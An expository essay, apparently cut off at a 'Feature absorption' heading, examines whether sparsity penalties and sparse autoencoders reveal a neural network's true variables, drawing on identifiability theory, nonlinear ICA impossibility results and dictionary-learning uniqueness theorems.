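# Does training a neural network to be sparsely decomposable reveal its true variables or impose ours?

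## What "true variables" can mean and how sparsity enters training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, to improve its outputs. A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and nobody decides beforehand what any of its activations should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they represent after training.

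A network would be simplest to interpret if each neuron had one meaning. Some neurons come close, such as those active on French text and little else, and are called monosemantic. But even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on the model's predictions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which switching off one French-text neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers now mostly study features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.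 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and influence the behaviour that goes with it.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with two neurons that has to represent amounts of red, green and blue. Giving each colour its own neuron would leave one colour out. The layer can instead represent the colours as three arrows of length one from the origin, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Scaling each arrow by the amount of its colour and adding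 the three gives a point in the plane.

We can read back the amount of a colour by taking the dot product of the point with that colour's arrow. Pure red of strength t gives the readings t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the two false readings and leaves exactly the right answer. Red and green together at full strength give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right colours but at half their strength. If all three colours are equally strong, the arrows cancel, so white lands on the same point as black and no decoder can tell them apart.

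So the scheme works only while few features are active at once. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), also share a point. If at most two colours may be present, the point can only mean dark red. Only the assumption of sparsity rules out salmon, so an analyst who makes that assumption will report dark red whichever colour went in.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features represented by perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though a productive one.

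### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The set of learned directions is a dictionary, and the standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. Write h for the activation vector of the network under study. The SAE computes

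z = σ(Uh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

Here U and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. The vector z is much longer than h. Each of its entries is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction, so that ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training minimises the average of

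‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

Ideally, training would minimise L0, the number of nonzero entries in z. But a small change in the weights almost never changes this count, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The sum of the entries' absolute values is an imperfect substitute. An SAE could lower this sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match, so designers usually fix the directions at length one. Even then, penalising the sum makes active latents smaller than accurate reconstruction requires. The TopK rule avoids this shrinkage by dropping the sparsity term. The encoder instead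 keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is at most K on every input.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the word "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the features that the model is supposed to contain. According to Shi and colleagues, *Gemma Scope* also cautions that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

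Researchers commonly judge an SAE on a language model by its L0 and its cross-entropy gap. Cross-entropy is the model's prediction loss, the average negative log of the probability it gave the actual next token. The gap is how much this loss rises when ĥ replaces h at the chosen layer and the later layers run on ĥ. A low L0 with a small gap counts as a good result. Neither measure involves comparing the latents with a list of correct features, because nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

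### Changing the network as well as the tool

In everything so far the network is finished. The activations are fixed data, and only the SAE adjusts. Training for decomposability removes that restriction. In its most direct form, the dictionary penalty, the SAE's losses join the network's own:

total loss = prediction loss + α × (reconstruction loss + sparsity term)

Now the total can fall because the dictionary has moved towards the activations or because the activations have moved towards something a dictionary can describe. It can also fall for unwanted reasons, for example when the network reduces its reconstruction error just by making all its activations smaller. To prevent this, *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a LessWrong post on joint training in a very small language model, divides the error by the size of the activations.

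Barez and colleagues call the wider family interpretability by design. Some of these methods still use an external dictionary, but they prepare it first and then adapt the network to it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tune an SAE so that its directions overlap less, freeze those directions, insert the SAE into a language model and then adapt the model around it.

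Other methods need no dictionary because they make the network's own activations or weights sparse. Methods with sparse activations aim for only a few neurons to be strongly active on any input. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an early design, multiplies each neuron's value by a number between 0 and 1 that is large only for the strongest neurons, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. Methods with sparse weights limit the number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. In that setting, L0 counts nonzero weights rather than active latents.

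A circuit is a small set of network parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues avoid building circuits from learned dictionary elements because, they argue, such circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's mechanism. That seems right, but weight sparsity may not avoid the problem. It applies the pressure towards sparsity during training rather than analysis, and so produces a different network.

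### Three senses of "true variables"

Whether such training finds the true variables depends on what they are supposed to be true of, and the literature contains at least three answers.

The data's variables are the factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture, or the language and subject of a text. The dense network's variables are the quantities that a network trained without sparsity pressure computes with. Early SAE work targeted these. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) models activations as sparse sums of unknown "ground truth network features", which are features of the network, not of the world. The sparse network's variables are the quantities that a network trained under sparsity pressure computes with. Miller and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate studying causes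 in the process behind the data from studying interventions inside a model. Data alone cannot identify the causes in that process without further assumptions.

The variables in the data can differ from the variables a network uses. Suppose that in a collection of texts, being in French and being about Paris nearly always occur together. An ordinary dense network trained on these texts might store both along one direction, since separate directions would take up room and improve few predictions. If an SAE then returns a single "French and Paris" latent, that latent matches the network's variable but merges two of the data's. Shi and colleagues make the general point that one cannot call a merged latent an error before saying what it was meant to recover.

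Suppose a second network, trained under sparsity pressure, ends up with one unit for French and another for Paris. An analyst who finds both units has found the variables of the data and of the sparse network, but would be wrong to attribute them to the dense network. Suppose instead that the second network has one unit for French texts about Paris and another for all other French texts. This is sparser, because a French text about Paris now activates one unit instead of two. A correct description of these units would match neither the data's variables nor the dense network's single direction.

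Being a true variable is separate from being one a person can name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, so the fact that a latent is easy to label doesn't establish whether any network relies on it.

The evidence required differs too. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from lowest to highest: (1) the activations carry some information about the feature; (2) a stated kind of decoder can read it out accurately; (3) the method recovers the feature's direction itself, up to order, sign and scale; (4) replacing the activation with the reconstruction preserves behaviour; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route; and (6) the account correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. A small cross-entropy gap supports the fourth claim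 but not the fifth or sixth. Claims about the data's variables require recovering the directions themselves, which we can check only when we know the generating factors. Claims about the dense network's variables require interventions in the dense network, and success inside the sparse network can't substitute for them.

### What the penalty could be doing

Suppose sparse training succeeds by the usual measures, so that L0 is lower, the cross-entropy gap is smaller, and the network predicts as well as before. This result could have several explanations.

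The penalty may have revealed variables already in use. If so, a network trained without the penalty computes with the same quantities, and the penalty only arranges them more conveniently, for instance with less overlap between directions.

Many internal arrangements can produce the same predictions, so the sparsity penalty may instead have replaced the variables an ordinary network would use with different ones. The new variables would be real in the sense that the sparse network computes with them, but they would be poor evidence about any other network.

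Alternatively, the network may still use its old variables where the sparsity measure misses them, whether in small activations, in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, in a layer without a penalty, or inside latents that each bundle several features. Barez and colleagues describe an example in SoLU, where weaker neurons remained polysemantic and a later rescaling step could amplify their small activations again. The LessWrong post on joint training raises the possibility of bundled latents but reports no evidence of them in its own model. A penalty could also produce a mix of these outcomes, revealing some variables, replacing others and missing the rest.

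Hidden variables are the easiest of these to test for. Researchers can use ablation, which replaces the activation of some part of the network with zero, its average or another value to see what depends on it. If the behaviour survives when everything outside the identified variables is ablated, nothing outside them was essential to it. The behaviour should also fail when only the identified variables are ablated. Testing for bundling requires a further check of whether intervening on a single latent disturbs several unrelated behaviours. Another sparsity score is weaker evidence. A new SAE trained on the finished network is a fairer test than the one trained alongside it, but it relies on the same assumption about what features look like and so misses many of the same variables.

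Even if a network passes all these tests, the sparsity penalty may have replaced the variables an ordinary network would learn rather than revealed them. To find out, one needs an ordinary dense network trained on the same data to a similar loss. For each variable in the sparse network, one looks for a corresponding direction in the dense network and intervenes on it. If the penalty revealed existing variables, the interventions should have matching effects, and unusual failures predicted from the sparse network's mechanism should also occur in the dense one. If the penalty replaced them, interventions that work in the sparse network would have little effect on the corresponding directions in the dense one, or the two networks would fail on different inputs. Being able to read the sparse network's variables from the dense network's activations is not enough, because, as Shi and colleagues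 point out, even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input readable by a linear map.

This comparison needs a baseline. Two dense networks trained from different random weights may not agree on all their variables, so we should expect some disagreement between a sparse and a dense network whatever the penalty does. We should therefore measure how much more the sparse network differs from the dense ones than they differ from each other. When a method adapts an existing model, a more direct check is to run the same interventions on the model before and after.

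## Why data alone cannot single out the variables

Recovering the data's variables means working backwards from observations to the factors that produced them. Suppose a program draws discs. For each image it picks two random numbers, z1 for the disc's size and z2 for its brightness, and a fixed procedure G turns them into an image x = G(z1, z2). An analyst who has only the images wants to recover z1 and z2.

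Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its unknowns always produce different distributions of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. We cannot distinguish these two settings from the tosses, however many we observe.

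### Two Gaussian variables

The discs raise the same difficulty if z1 and z2 are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

w2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

w1 and w2 are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z1 and z2, which is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. So w1 and w2 are independent standard Gaussians, just as z1 and z2 are. They also carry the same information as z1 and z2, since z1 = (w1 + w2)/√2 and z2 = (w1 − w2)/√2.

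A second program picks w1 and w2 at random, computes z1 and z2 from them, and then draws the disc with G. Its images have exactly the same distribution as the first program's, but neither w1 nor w2 is the size of the disc. Raising w1 by one unit raises both size and brightness by about 0.71 units. Someone could tell which program they had by opening it and changing one number at a time, but not by collecting more images.

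The sum and difference are only one of infinitely many alternatives. The joint density of two standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many (z1, z2) pairs is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors, and they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain it by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and n measurements have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² unknown coefficients for combining n factors.

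### Why linear mixtures are easier

If the variables are not Gaussian and combine linearly, the ambiguity nearly disappears. Independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for this case, models the observations as x = Az, where A is an unknown matrix and the entries of z are independent. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, describes Gaussian sources as the one important exception to the rule that x determines A and z up to reordering, rescaling and shifting. Comon's classical theorem allows at most one Gaussian source. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that the proof relies on the fact that two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

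For example, two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square when plotted against each other. Their sum, w1, and difference, w2, fill a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, w1 is at its maximum and w2 must be zero, but when w1 is zero, w2 can take a wide range of values. So w1 carries information about w2, and an analyst looking for independent variables can reject the pair.

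Sparse variables, which are close to zero most of the time and occasionally large, are also far from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is very similar to ICA, and that the only real differences are that dictionary learning allows noise and more components than measurements.

All this depends on the mixture being linear, and the pixels of an image are not a linear function of a disc's size. Without linearity, independence is too easy to achieve to single out the true variables. Georges Darmois gave a general method for constructing independent variables in the early 1950s. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated. Suppose we keep height but replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the new variable is independent of height. We could also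 keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, which gives another independent pair. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the order of the measurements is arbitrary. Stretching each variable separately can then give it any distribution, so knowing the true variables' distributions would not help us choose between the pairs.

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalized this result. If the function that mixes the sources can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by more than trivial changes such as order and scale.

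### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Machine-learning researchers later took up the problem under the name disentanglement. Informally, a representation is usually called disentangled if changing one of the data's variables changes only one coordinate of the representation, and completely entangled if changing any one variable changes every coordinate. Many researchers hoped that a suitable training penalty would produce disentangled representations from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data.

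Their theorem concerns two or more independent variables z = (z1, …, zd) with a joint density p(z) = p(z1) × … × p(zd). For any such z there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. (Formally, every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero.) The proof constructs f in four steps:

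1. Replace each variable by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate them with an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The cloud is round, so the results are again independent standard Gaussians, but each is now a mixture of all the old ones.
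4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time, to restore the original distributions.

Only step 3 combines different coordinates, so f mixes all of them whenever A does. Locatello and colleagues set A to I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length one. The entries of A are 1 − 2vᵢ² on the diagonal and −2vᵢvⱼ elsewhere, so it is easy to choose a v that makes every entry nonzero. Different choices of v give the infinite family. In two dimensions, one choice gives the sum and difference from the disc example, apart from order and sign.

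For example, if two variables are uniform between 0 and 1 and step 3 uses the sum and difference, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after step 3, and finally (0.76, 0.24). Raising only the first variable, from 0.50 to 0.84, gives the point (0.84, 0.84), which becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). This change to one original variable changes both new ones, yet the new variables fill the unit square as evenly as the old ones did. A rotation alone would have revealed the change by turning the square into a diamond, but with f the result is still a square.

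Suppose that G produces the images from z. Undoing f and then applying G produces the same images from f(z). A method that receives only images cannot tell these two accounts apart, so whatever representation it returns must be entangled with respect to at least one of z and f(z). Locatello and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that the result holds even with infinitely many observations.

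Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their result resembles the one from 1999, and say their new contribution is to construct completely entangled alternatives explicitly. Their proof requires independent variables, but *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem remains without independence. A deep latent-variable model is unidentifiable whenever it assumes one fixed distribution for its hidden variables, whatever that distribution is.

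### The experiment with 12,000 models

A theorem about arbitrary data doesn't establish how methods behave on ordinary images, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network turns an image into a few latents and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latents towards a fixed distribution, usually independent standard Gaussians, for which rotation is undetectable. Each variant changes the training objective in its own way, for example by penalizing statistical dependence between latents.

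The study covered six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets with known generating factors, for a total of more than 12,000 models. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights. Six scores measured how well each model's latents matched the known factors.

The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. Because of the seed, a model with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting. Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and an eighth data set, of robotic-arm photographs, in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), and the 37% and 59% figures did not change. They had fixed the range of penalty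 strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with more tuning.

A VAE's encoder gives each latent an average value plus random noise. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy latents less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the averages as the representation, and for several methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew. So a falling penalty term was poor evidence that the latents in that representation were independent, let alone that they were the right variables.

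Large differences between runs would matter less if one could pick out the good runs. But quantities that can be measured without labels, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one data set, where labels were available, and reusing them for new runs. With a new seed but the same data set and score, this did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed too. In their commentary, they mention a later heuristic that selects models by their stability. That may make results more repeatable, but runs that share an inductive bias could also agree on the wrong variables.

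Even with labels, different scores sometimes ranked models differently. *A Sober Look* compares two models that look about equally disentangled. The first had the higher mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77). The mutual information gap penalises spreading one factor over several latents but not packing several factors into one latent, whereas DCI disentanglement penalises the packing. An interpretability researcher worried about latents that bundle several features would want a score like DCI disentanglement.

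Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled representations have the practical benefit of letting a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the known factors and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with a higher ratio. They were associated with higher accuracy on some data sets, but this may only mean that the scores partly measure how much information the latents contain. The negative result is limited because few of the models were reliably disentangled, and the commentary cites other work that found benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

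We would expect the seed to have a large effect if many different solutions fit the data equally well and chance decided between them. The large effect doesn't prove this, since training can also get stuck in poor solutions when a unique best one exists. The failure to find good runs without labels is more directly relevant to sparse training, where researchers usually have no labels either.

### What the theorem leaves open

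The theorem rules out a method that works whatever process generated the data, but it allows one that relies on a true assumption about that process. Locatello and colleagues say that inductive biases are needed in both the method and the data: the method must favour some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the favoured solutions are the right ones. A researcher can build the preference into the method, but whether it suits the data depends on how the data were generated.

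One way to single out the variables is to observe something besides the images. Suppose the disc program has two modes, and each image is labeled with its mode. Brightness has variance 1 in both modes, while size has variance 1 in mode A and 4 in mode B. The sum and difference are independent in mode A, but in mode B their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. An analyst who requires independence in both modes can therefore rule them out, which would be impossible with data from mode A alone.

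Khemakhem and colleagues generalize this idea in a theorem. The label can be a class, a time index or almost any other observed quantity, as long as the hidden variables are independent once the label is known and their distributions change enough with it. With n hidden variables, each governed by k changing parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of the label. For the discs, that means three modes if only the variances change. Different settings of the variables must also produce different noise-free observations. Under some further technical conditions, the method recovers the variables, except for their order and a separate transformation of each one's scale. But if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change with the label, the rotations remain undetectable.

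In a test on artificial data with five sources and 40 labelled segments, the latents this method learned had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE and two of the variants from the large experiment failed to recover the sources. The test data were built to meet the theorem's conditions, so the result shows that the method can work when those conditions hold, but it is no evidence that they hold in natural data.

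Order in time can also help identify the sources. If two sources are independent processes, the present value of one is independent of the other's past and future values, and Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that these extra requirements exclude many false solutions. Paired observations help too, because two recordings of the same scene, each distorted in its own way, can together determine sources that neither determines alone. Text is also ordered, so a language model's training data are not the isolated samples that the impossibility results assume. But to apply the positive theorems, one would have to show that the variables behind text change over time in the particular ways the theorems require.

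Other approaches restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the function preserves angles, the solution for two variables is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, choose the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes that the sources influence the observations in a sufficiently sparse pattern, which removes the need for labels.

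### Sparsity as an inductive bias

A sparsity penalty is an assumption of this sort. It ranks descriptions that fit the data equally well, and whether the top-ranked one contains the data's variables depends on what those variables are like. For the Gaussian disc variables, the penalty ranks the candidate pairs equally, because |w1| + |w2| has the same average as |z1| + |z2|. Training on a finite sample would still return some pair, but which one would depend on chance variation in the sample.

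The theorem's f(z) has the same distribution as z, so any penalty that depends only on the distribution of the latents has the same average value for both. This holds even if the variables in z are nearly always close to zero. A sparsity penalty alone therefore cannot distinguish z from f(z) when the decoder can be any function. The theorem does not cover variables that are often exactly zero, because they have no density. An SAE is more constrained because its decoder is linear, and recovering the original activations from f(z) would generally require a nonlinear one.

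This protection is weaker in joint training, where the activations can change to suit the dictionary. The earlier layers could, in principle, compute the entangled variables and arrange them along straight directions, and the later layers could undo the mixing before making a prediction. The prediction loss and the sparsity penalty could both be as low as before. Gradient descent may well avoid such a roundabout solution, but then the result depends on a second inductive bias, towards simpler computations, that is not part of the loss.

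Interventions can still test claims about the dense network's variables, but learning a dictionary only from a sample of activations doesn't use interventions, so the result too depends on the learning method's assumptions.

The penalty can be trusted to reveal the data's variables only where they are sparse in the way it assumes. That is plausible for whether a text is in French, since most texts in a mixed collection are not, but much less plausible for the size of a disc, because every disc has one.

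## When sparsity makes the variables unique, and when it favours the wrong ones

Suppose two independent variables, z1 and z2, are each nonzero on 10% of inputs, in varying amounts. The expected L0 is then 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. If we replace them with w1 and w2, the scaled sum and difference from the disc example, we rotate the axes by 45 degrees. Unless z1 and z2 cancel exactly, w1 and w2 are both nonzero whenever either original variable is, which is on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of inputs. The expected L0 therefore rises to 0.38. This rotation was undetectable with Gaussian variables, but here we can reject it by counting the nonzero coordinates.

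The gap narrows as the variables are nonzero more often. If each is nonzero with probability p, the rotation multiplies the expected L0 by 2 − p. This nearly doubles the count when the variables are rarely nonzero and leaves it unchanged when they always are. Training usually replaces L0 with the sum of absolute values, which is less dependable. If the nonzero amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this sum is lower for z1 and z2 than for the rotated pair when p is below about 88%, and higher when p is above that.

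### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Superposition makes this problem harder in language models. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) treat the general case, where each observation y equals Aa, A is a matrix of m directions in n dimensions, and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. An analyst who sees only the observations might find another dictionary B, also with m directions, that reproduces every observation exactly using codes with at most k nonzero entries. Hillar and Sommer prove that B must then contain the same directions as A, up to order and scale, as long as A's directions do not overlap too much and the original codes are varied enough.

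The condition on overlap is that no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same observation. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The three colour arrows meet it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since one-third red lands on the same point as minus one-third each of green and blue. Forbidding negative amounts, as a ReLU does, rules out the second code. Random directions meet the condition with very high probability if n is at least Ck log(m/k), where C is a constant. So the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only slowly with the total number of features.

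To see why the codes must be varied, suppose that exactly two features are active on each input. Inputs with French and law active lie in the plane spanned by the French and law directions. With enough inputs in that plane, any rival dictionary must also have two directions that span it. The same holds for the plane of French and sport. The two planes meet only along the French direction, so the rival dictionary must have a direction there too. If French occurred only with law, the data would fix the plane but not the directions within it.

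Covering every combination takes a lot of data. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random samples from each possible set of k features are enough. For 1,000 features with three active at a time, that means four samples from each of about 166 million sets, or about 665 million samples in total. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning has succeeded with far fewer in computer experiments.

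The theorem compares dictionaries with the same m and k, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore let both numbers vary. They assume that every combination of K features occurs in sufficiently varied amounts, and consider only dictionaries with limited overlap. To fit the data exactly, such a dictionary must use at least K active features on some inputs, or at least 2K if it has fewer directions than the true dictionary.

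These results apply to any method that reconstructs the observations exactly within the sparsity limit, but they do not guarantee that a method will do so. Hillar and Sommer leave that question open, since dictionary learning is generally non-convex and an algorithm can stop at a poor solution.

### Sparse links instead of sparse values

So far the decoder has been linear. When it can be any function, sparse values alone cannot identify the variables, as the previous section explained, but sparse dependencies between the variables can help. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each variable depends on only a few others.

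Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a scene with a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball. An analyst sees images of the scene and the commands sent to the robot, and wants to recover the three positions. A command directly affects only the robot. The tree affects the robot and the ball, which can bounce off it, but neither can move the tree. If we replace the positions of the robot and the tree with their sum and difference, a command changes both new variables, so a diagram of what affects what needs an extra arrow. Lachapelle and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to learn the variables and the diagram together, with a penalty on the number of arrows.

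They prove that this recovers the variables, except for their order and a separate rescaling of each, under a fairly long list of assumptions. Most of these resemble the conditions in the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues, with the past and the commands in place of a label. The true diagram must also satisfy a connectivity condition. If everything affected everything else, there would be no sparse diagram to find. Experiments on simulated data agreed with the theory.

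Neither this theorem nor the result in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* requires variables to be usually zero. They therefore cover variables like the tree's position, which a penalty on active latents fits poorly because the tree always has a position.

The idea resembles training with sparse weights more than with sparse activations. But the arrows in the theorem describe the process that generated the data, whereas the sparse connections in a weight-sparse transformer are between its own neurons. The theorem would apply to such a network only if the pattern of its connections corresponded to the pattern of the arrows.

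### What an SAE can recover

An SAE is more limited than the unrestricted solver in the uniqueness theorems, because its encoder must compute every latent with one matrix multiplication and a simple activation function. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity term, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. It assumes that the features are independent and equally likely to be zero, and that no two feature directions point even partly the same way. As the probability of being zero approaches one, the best SAE recovers the features exactly, because almost every input then has at most one active feature and no others interfere with it. With as many latents as features, this solution is also unique.

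Recovery generally fails when several features are active. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions 120 degrees apart, like the colour arrows, and amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An optimal SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so one feature shrinks and two vanish. Part of this loss occurs before encoding, because equal amounts in the three directions cancel, as they did for the colours. Amounts of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would therefore produce the same activation, and the encoder causes only the further drop to 0.3, 0 and 0. A practical SAE has offsets and usually a separate decoder, so it may not return these exact numbers.

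### Whether training finds the best solution

Even if the best dictionary is unique and correct, training may stop at a different one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a small example with two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. An SAE with two latents could represent both perfectly. But if one latent responds to both features with decoder direction (1/2, 1/2), and the other is dead (never active), the SAE reconstructs each feature as (1/2, 1/2), for a total squared error of 1. The gradient is nevertheless zero. A small change to only the encoder or only the decoder does not help, and the dead latent receives no signal that would make it active again.

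Tang and colleagues prove that similar stopping points exist for many ways of grouping several features under one latent. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared ordinary SAE training with a run in which they reset dead latents after 5,000 steps. The reset led to a lower final loss, so the ordinary run had not found the best solution.

They also show that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the features. Their loss has no separate sparsity term, so only the activation function keeps the code sparse. This is a good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as evidence that the features are correct.

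*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent activates rarely but never stops activating altogether. The paper proves that the algorithm recovers all the features if the data come from a statistical model in which each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions in non-negative amounts, and if further conditions hold. The proof covers both whether the data determine the features and whether training finds them, but it can't show that a language model's activations fit the statistical model. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a refined version of the algorithm learned more consistent features across training runs than a TopK SAE did.

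Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also aim for consistency in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, whether or not these are the true ones. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same input. They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both have low reconstruction error, the directions that occur together overlap little, and the combinations of active latents are varied enough.

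Nelson and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely two runs agreed on which latents were active, from 0 to 1. On artificial data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, a standard TopK SAE scored 0.11. The score rose to nearly 1.00 when they allowed negative latents, penalised overlap between directions and gave the encoder several steps of computation. Part of the improvement came from the negative latents, which suited this data because the true amounts could be negative.

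On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the TopK SAE scored 0.40 and the fully modified version 0.38, though the fully modified version had the lowest reconstruction error. Allowing negative latents and changing nothing else gave the best score, 0.63. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full version's poor result to optimisation. But the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and the full version had an error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length one, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data. It is also possible that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of the assumed kind.

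If two runs find different variables, at most one can be right, so consistency across runs is a sensible minimum requirement. It is not enough, though, because if the sparsest description is not the true one, every run could find the same wrong variables.

### Feature absorption

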